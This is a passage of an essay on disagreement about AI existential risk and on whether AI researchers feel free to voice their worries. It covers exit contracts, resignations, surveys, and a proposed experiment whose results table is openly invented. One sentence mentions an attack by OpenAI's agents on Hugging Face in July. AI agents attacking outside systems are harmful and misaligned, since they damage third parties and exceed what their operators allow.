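| Kind of premise | Share of what speakers said | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two of the guests, LeCun and Yampolskiy, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable but disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun expected AI to improve gradually and thought good systems could defend people against bad ones, much as a spam filter protects an inbox. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine and argued that people would get no second chance after a failure.

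This counts against the idea that the two sides are divided by how much they care about humanity. But they still disagree in substance, especially about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs on that topic, the two conclusions could not both be true, compared with 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effect on human relationships. Values also mattered much more in the debate over relationships. Guests who agreed that a chatbot made people feel less lonely could still disagree about whether its company was worth having.

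The study is clearly limited: one host chose all the guests, not all of them were researchers, and human coders checked the arguments of only thirty speakers. People often leave their values unstated because they think them obvious. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in missing premises, but a model may supply a more agreeable value than the speaker holds. Two people can agree that extinction is terrible but disagree about whether future generations count, as Ann and Carla do, or whether machines would be worthy successors, as Larry Page and Elon Musk reportedly did. So "mostly about causes and forecasts" seems right for the main dispute over danger, but less so for the arguments about what to do.

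If Koçak and colleagues are right, research can settle at least some of the disagreement. But they warn that the disagreement may "harden into conflicts of identity and value", in which case new evidence would help much less.

Two teams with very different forecasts have avoided this. One wrote *AI 2027*, the scenario that Steven Pinker mocked. The other was the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people could remain in control. In November 2025 Asterisk published a joint text by members of both teams setting out their common ground.

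They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment is unsolved, and that people should not let AI systems control critical infrastructure. Both supported audits and transparency, and wanted governments to get better at tracking what the companies were doing. They also agreed that it would generally be good for AI to spread through the economy, and an accelerationist could agree with that too.

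Most importantly, they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a very strong form of AGI, and that it will not if somebody builds and deploys such a system in the near future. Their remaining disagreement was mainly about how likely that is to happen soon. Narayanan and Kapoor could change their minds about the date without giving up their account of how ordinary technologies spread, and *AI 2027* could give a later date without treating superintelligence as safe.

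## Whether researchers feel free to voice uncertainty

The *AI 2027* team and its critics narrowed their dispute because each side said openly how it might be wrong. Critch and Krueger (2020) had warned that a catastrophe becomes more likely when people fail to assess the risk together because they have trouble talking about it. Their *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* is mostly a catalogue of 29 directions for technical research, but it also covers social conditions that raise the risk, such as this one and races between developers.

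Critch and Krueger described four ways this could happen. People might raise so many unreasonable alarms that others stop listening. The subject might become tied to political parties, as climate change has. Researchers might keep quiet for fear of spreading dangerous information. Or the subject might seem unserious because it reminds people of science fiction. "Doomer" was not yet the usual insult in 2020, but it draws on at least two of these problems by suggesting a false alarm and marking a political side.

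Critch and Krueger wanted somebody to check whether AI researchers "feel comfortable honestly expressing" their views to one another and to the public. They proposed no technical research on this and left it to social scientists.

### How worry can look rarer than it is

Researchers who hide their views can mislead one another without anyone lying. The result can be pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly thinks that few others do. In a 1993 study, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Each saw the others drinking and concluded that they were comfortable with it.

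In a hypothetical group of 100 AI researchers, 40 are worried about a catastrophe, but only 10 of them say so. Their colleagues can't tell the 30 silent researchers who are worried from the 60 who aren't, so everyone concludes that about one researcher in ten is worried. Speaking up now seems riskier than before. If only 15% of the worried researchers speak up the next year, their colleagues will hear from 6.

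The process can also run backward. Suppose that 10 of the 40 speak regardless of what others do, 10 would speak if they saw 12 others doing so, and 20 would speak if they saw 20. At first, only the first 10 speak. Then two people from the middle group lose patience and speak anyway. That makes 12, so the other eight in their group join them, which makes 20, and then the last 20 join too. An outsider could easily mistake the rise from 10 to 40 for a sudden panic, although nobody's opinion of AI has changed.

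The same thing can happen to doubters. In an organization devoted to AI safety, 40 of 100 people might privately think the danger is small but see only 10 colleagues admit it.

### Reasons to keep quiet

A worried researcher may say nothing for fear of being called a doomer, because a contract forbids criticism, or because speaking would mean losing money or a career. The researcher may also doubt that a guess deserves publication. These causes call for different remedies. A legislature can void a contract, but it can't stop colleagues from mocking researchers who speak up. Sincere doubt may need no remedy, since scientists are supposed to be reluctant to publish guesses.

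Fear of being called a doomer could especially discourage researchers from saying they are unsure. Someone who says "perhaps 10%, but I could be far off in either direction" is mostly expressing uncertainty. If listeners conclude only that the speaker is a doomer, the speaker would have been safer saying nothing.

Most of the evidence about these causes is testimony, largely from people who did speak. It leaves out people whom a contract or an insult silenced permanently.

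### Krueger and Hinton in 2023

David Krueger (2023) wrote *Facing AI extinction* shortly after the White House press secretary laughed at a question about whether AI might kill everyone. He asked why so many AI researchers dismissed the risk. He had once assumed they must have good reasons, but after ten years in the field he thought the main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and dismiss their worries as science fiction.

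This is some evidence of something close to fear of the label, since a researcher who had watched colleagues laugh at outsiders would expect the same treatment. But Krueger also thought that many researchers didn't know the arguments, and so weren't hiding anything. Field likewise suggested that unfamiliarity explains some skepticism, though his evidence was weak. Krueger's account is also one worried researcher's explanation of why others disagree with him, and many of them would say they had heard the arguments and found them poor.

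He also pointed out that no safe experiment can show for certain whether an AI system will kill everyone. Researchers in a field that values experiments will tend to dismiss a worry that no experiment can settle. Such honest doubt about what counts as evidence would keep some researchers quiet even if nobody had ever used the word "doomer".

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023. After a newspaper implied that he had left in order to criticize the company, he corrected it, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and had little left to fear for his career. His explanation suggests tact toward an employer rather than fear of being insulted. Such tact can restrain people even when no contract does and no one has threatened them.

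### Contracts in 2024

The clearest case of enforced silence came to light in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on the exit agreements OpenAI gave departing employees. Employees had to promise never to disparage the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that spring and later backed California's SB 1047, refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

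Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. But the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or had signed one.

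In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism over risks, to set up a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because these cover illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

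Those six signatures are good evidence of fear, which the letter attributes to contracts and retaliation. Neither depends much on labels, since an agreement not to disparage a company covers someone who thinks its product is biased as well as someone who thinks it might end the world. California's SB 53 later gave some protection to employees who report serious risks.

People can also leave for milder reasons. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 on apparently good terms. He expected more freedom to publish outside the company, and OpenAI offered to support his work.

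### The insiders of 2026

By the summer of 2026, employees could say much more under their own names. That July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies issued *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that there was "a real risk" of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that progress. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to "establish common knowledge". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it, the opposite of pluralistic ignorance.

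The statement is strong evidence that by July people in these companies could admit this worry without much risk to their careers, but weaker evidence that they could disagree with their employers. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division had signed it, so an employee who signed was agreeing with the boss. The statement also asked only for the ability to slow down. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a "deadly race".

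When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives this some support. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside AI companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned".

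Coxon's remark comes closer than any other testimony to describing fear of the label, because someone who wants to "sound sensible" is worried about seeming like a crank. But an executive may also soften a warning to avoid alarming investors, or to keep a journalist from quoting one sentence of it without the qualifications. Coxon named nobody, so there is no way to compare what any executive said in the two settings. Some executives had also been blunt in public. The Washington Times (2026) recalls that a year earlier Amodei had put the chance of catastrophic consequences at 25%.

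If Coxon is right, employees at the companies knew that their colleagues were afraid, so there was no pluralistic ignorance among them, although the public didn't know. Benton (2026) gives the same impression in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writing that many former colleagues were "terrified" and that such views were "not fringe" inside the companies. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher who still worked at Anthropic, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Fortune (2026) reported that he was careful to say he was posting in a personal capacity.

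Benton's timing fits the pattern of people waiting for others to speak. He had left Anthropic two weeks earlier and meant to explain his decision eventually, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more immediately. Marks and Evan Hubinger had spoken up within hours of it. But events had also given people new reasons to worry, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Some of those who spoke in September may therefore have become alarmed only recently, rather than having kept earlier worries to themselves.

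Anthropic employees have to stay six months before their first shares vest, and Coxon told Axios that he left after four. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, which answers the charge of hype better than a statement of sincerity would, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. The vesting rule also gives worried employees a reason to stay, at least for a while, and those who stay usually have to choose their words more carefully than those who have left.

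Within two days, Lichtenberg (2026) had used the phrase "AI doomer moment" in a headline, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* applied the label "doomsayer" to Coxon himself. Coxon thought that "the word doom is kind of silly". These headlines show that a person who warns of extinction can expect a label, but not how many people keep quiet to avoid one.

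Other critics had a better complaint. Fortune reported that the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without citing specific negligence that people could correct. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for the news site Puck, said Coxon was not a whistleblower because he had revealed no private information. It is fair to expect such details from someone alleging wrongdoing, but expecting them in every warning would rule out most honest statements of uncertainty, because someone who suspects that a future system may be dangerous has no documents to leak.

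A few hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wrote that for the first time he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and added, "I'm honestly not sure." Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes him, though its headline names only Coxon. Clark still had his job, and his post accused nobody. The post is one of the few clear examples of a senior employee telling the public that he did not know.

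### Robinson and Bengio

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 product launches, resigned that autumn and published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's culture "broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes this as a complaint about speed rather than about silenced employees. Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing along with the systems.

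According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson also criticized a kind of optimism that assumes people will fix each problem as it appears. Optimism in this precise sense is an engineering assumption that someone can test. A company that works this way could let its staff voice any doubt and still leave them no time to act on it. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* that Robinson concluded that pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies. If so, he went public to add to that pressure, and we can learn little from his departure about whether people inside felt able to talk.

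At about the same time, reports appeared that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, in its article on Robinson's resignation, reported no connection to the dismissals. A company has to be able to protect its secrets, and the dismissals may have been justified. Even so, an employee who is unsure whether voicing a concern would count as revealing a secret may say less.

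On October 8, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026) appealed to researchers to resign and explained why he had spent years playing down colleagues' warnings. He attributed this to "motivated reasoning", not to fear of ridicule. He wrote that he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time, until ChatGPT made that impossible to keep up.

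A survey could not have detected the younger Bengio hiding his worry, because he had talked himself out of it. His case involves career and money only in the broad sense that people like to think well of their work. It also doesn't show how common the experience is, and having changed his mind, he may be too hard on his former reasons. He might have had decent grounds in 2015 for thinking that dangerous systems were far away.

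Bengio quoted Coxon on another reason for silence, an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as they can. Coxon had described it to Booth (2026) in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. If the description is right, these people would be defeatists in the ordinary sense, and they are building the technology rather than protesting against it. They also have no reason to speak, because they think it would change nothing.

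Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory he runs, when he gave his warning. He told readers that it lacked time and "people like you". His advice could also reduce dissent within the companies. Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 are worried. If half of them leave and unworried people replace them, only 20 are left to object from inside. Hubinger, who stayed, could still say things about Anthropic's plans that outsiders would struggle to learn.

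Some testimony is too vague to support much. Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safety research team at Anthropic, left earlier in 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He gave no specific reason for leaving, so the sentence is consistent with almost any explanation.

### Pressure in the other direction

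People who doubt the danger have their own complaints. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of how scholars study existential risk. Cremer later wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish it, partly because some people feared that funders connected to effective altruism would turn against them. Cremer and Kemp had criticized the field's methods without dismissing existential risk, and someone who dismissed it outright might have expected a worse reaction.

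This testimony, like the OpenAI contracts, is evidence that people fear for their money and careers. But the critique was published, and many effective altruists read it. The following year, some of them ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of their movement. The prizes show that the movement's leaders wanted criticism, though a young researcher may still wonder whether a funder will welcome it.

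*In partial defence of p(doom)* took an answer below 1% as a sign of ignorance. A newcomer who expects other people to do the same has a reason to say 5%. Social pressure of this kind can push a group's estimates upward even if nobody threatens to withdraw a grant.

Each side also attributes the other's views to psychological failings. Koçak and colleagues found six speakers who argued that complacency or denial delays safety work, with researchers censoring themselves or refusing to face unsettling risks, and one who attributed talk of extinction to male status anxiety. The speakers made these claims in interviews, and nobody had measured any of them. Either explanation makes an honest change of mind harder, because it implies in advance that people's stated reasons are not their real ones.

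Requests for a probability can also make uncertainty hard to voice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from. A person who agrees with them cannot honestly answer "What's your p(doom)?" with a figure. But refusing to give one can look evasive, and listeners can easily take "I don't know" to mean that the risk is low.

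Jan Leike, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, has given his p(doom) as "10–90%". That may be the most honest answer for someone who thinks the danger is serious and the odds unknowable. But a range doesn't fit on a chart that ranks people by p(doom), and plotting its midpoint, 50%, would put him firmly among the doomers. Interviewers could ask for a range and accept "no number" as an answer, and still get most of the benefit of the question.

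### What surveys can tell

Surveys can reach people who never make a public statement. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to studying whether AI researchers would speak out. In the autumn of 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 replied (17%). They asked what the researchers would do if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

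Among researchers who opposed such work, 75% said they would avoid working on it themselves, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Of all the researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online. Unlike a public complaint, a threat to resign can stay private, and the researcher can withdraw it at no loss if the employer gives way.

Zhang and colleagues measured what people said they would do, and it is easier to say you would object than to do it. Autonomous weapons are also an easy case because 58% of researchers strongly opposed work on them, so an objector could expect many others to agree. Worry about extinction was a less respectable opinion in 2019, and asking about it would probably have produced lower figures. Still, the survey suggests that many researchers who object will never be heard outside their organization.

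Psychologists have studied self-censorship among themselves more directly. In 2021 Cory Clark and colleagues surveyed 470 psychology professors at American universities about ten controversial claims. Almost all worried about social consequences if they stated their own beliefs, and those with tenure worried as much as those without. Yet most opposed punishing colleagues for controversial conclusions. If the answers were sincere, the professors feared a punishment that most of their colleagues did not want to impose. The same questions would work well for AI researchers.

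Climate science offers the closest parallel. Critch and Krueger cite an argument by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) that climate scientists may understate their estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, a tendency Brysse and colleagues called "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed it partly to scientific norms of restraint, which lead scientists to ask for more evidence before accepting a dramatic conclusion than a dull one. Such caution is a form of honest doubt, though it can do as much damage as fear. Brysse and colleagues could also compare some old projections with later observations, and they found, for example, that the sea had risen at a rate near the top of the projected range. Nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction from AI in this way, and researchers could be overstating the risk as easily as understating it.

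There is better evidence that pluralistic ignorance affects talk about the climate. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues (2022) asked 6,119 Americans about several climate policies. Between 66% and 80% supported them, but people guessed that only 37–43% did. Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim (2016) found that people who were worried about the climate were less willing to discuss it if they wrongly thought others weren't worried. They expected to look less competent, rather than less likable, if they spoke up. If AI researchers are similar, being called a "doomer" may be harmful mostly because it suggests that a person doesn't understand the technology.

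### A study of the label itself

None of this work isolates the effect of the labels. To do that, researchers would have to vary the label while keeping everything else the same.

They could invite AI researchers to estimate the chance of catastrophe for a public report, and assign each person at random to one of four groups. Everyone would first read a short article about a colleague who puts the chance at 10%. Half of the copies would describe the colleague as "a machine learning researcher", and half as "an AI doomer". Half of the readers of each version would then answer anonymously, and the other half would agree to have their answer printed beside their name. The report would have to be real, because otherwise the study would measure intentions again.

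With invented results, the share of participants who give an estimate of at least 5% might look like this.

| How participants answer | Article says "researcher" | Article says "AI doomer" |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymously | 40% | 40% |
| Under their own names | 32% | 20% |

The label makes no difference to the anonymous answers, so it has not changed what people believe. Attaching names to the answers lowers the figure by 8 percentage points even without the label, perhaps because people think of their employers or doubt that their guess is worth printing. The label lowers it by another 12 points in this example, an effect nobody has measured. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% probability would take about 470 people in each group, or roughly 1,900 in total, which is fewer than Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023.

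Participants should be free to give a range or decline to give a number, since the label might make people vaguer without changing their estimates. They should also guess what percentage of the others will say 5% or more. If 40% say it anonymously and the average guess is 15%, that would be pluralistic ignorance. Comparing university researchers with company employees would help show how much contracts and shares matter. A second version could test pressure on doubters. The article would call a colleague who puts the chance at 0.1% either "a researcher" or "an accelerationist", and AI safety researchers would be the readers of the report.

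People who are already afraid of the label might refuse to take part, so the organizers would need to assign the groups before asking for names and count those who dropped out then. The experiment would also expose people to the label only once, while someone who has heard it at work for three years may have stopped noticing it or left the field.
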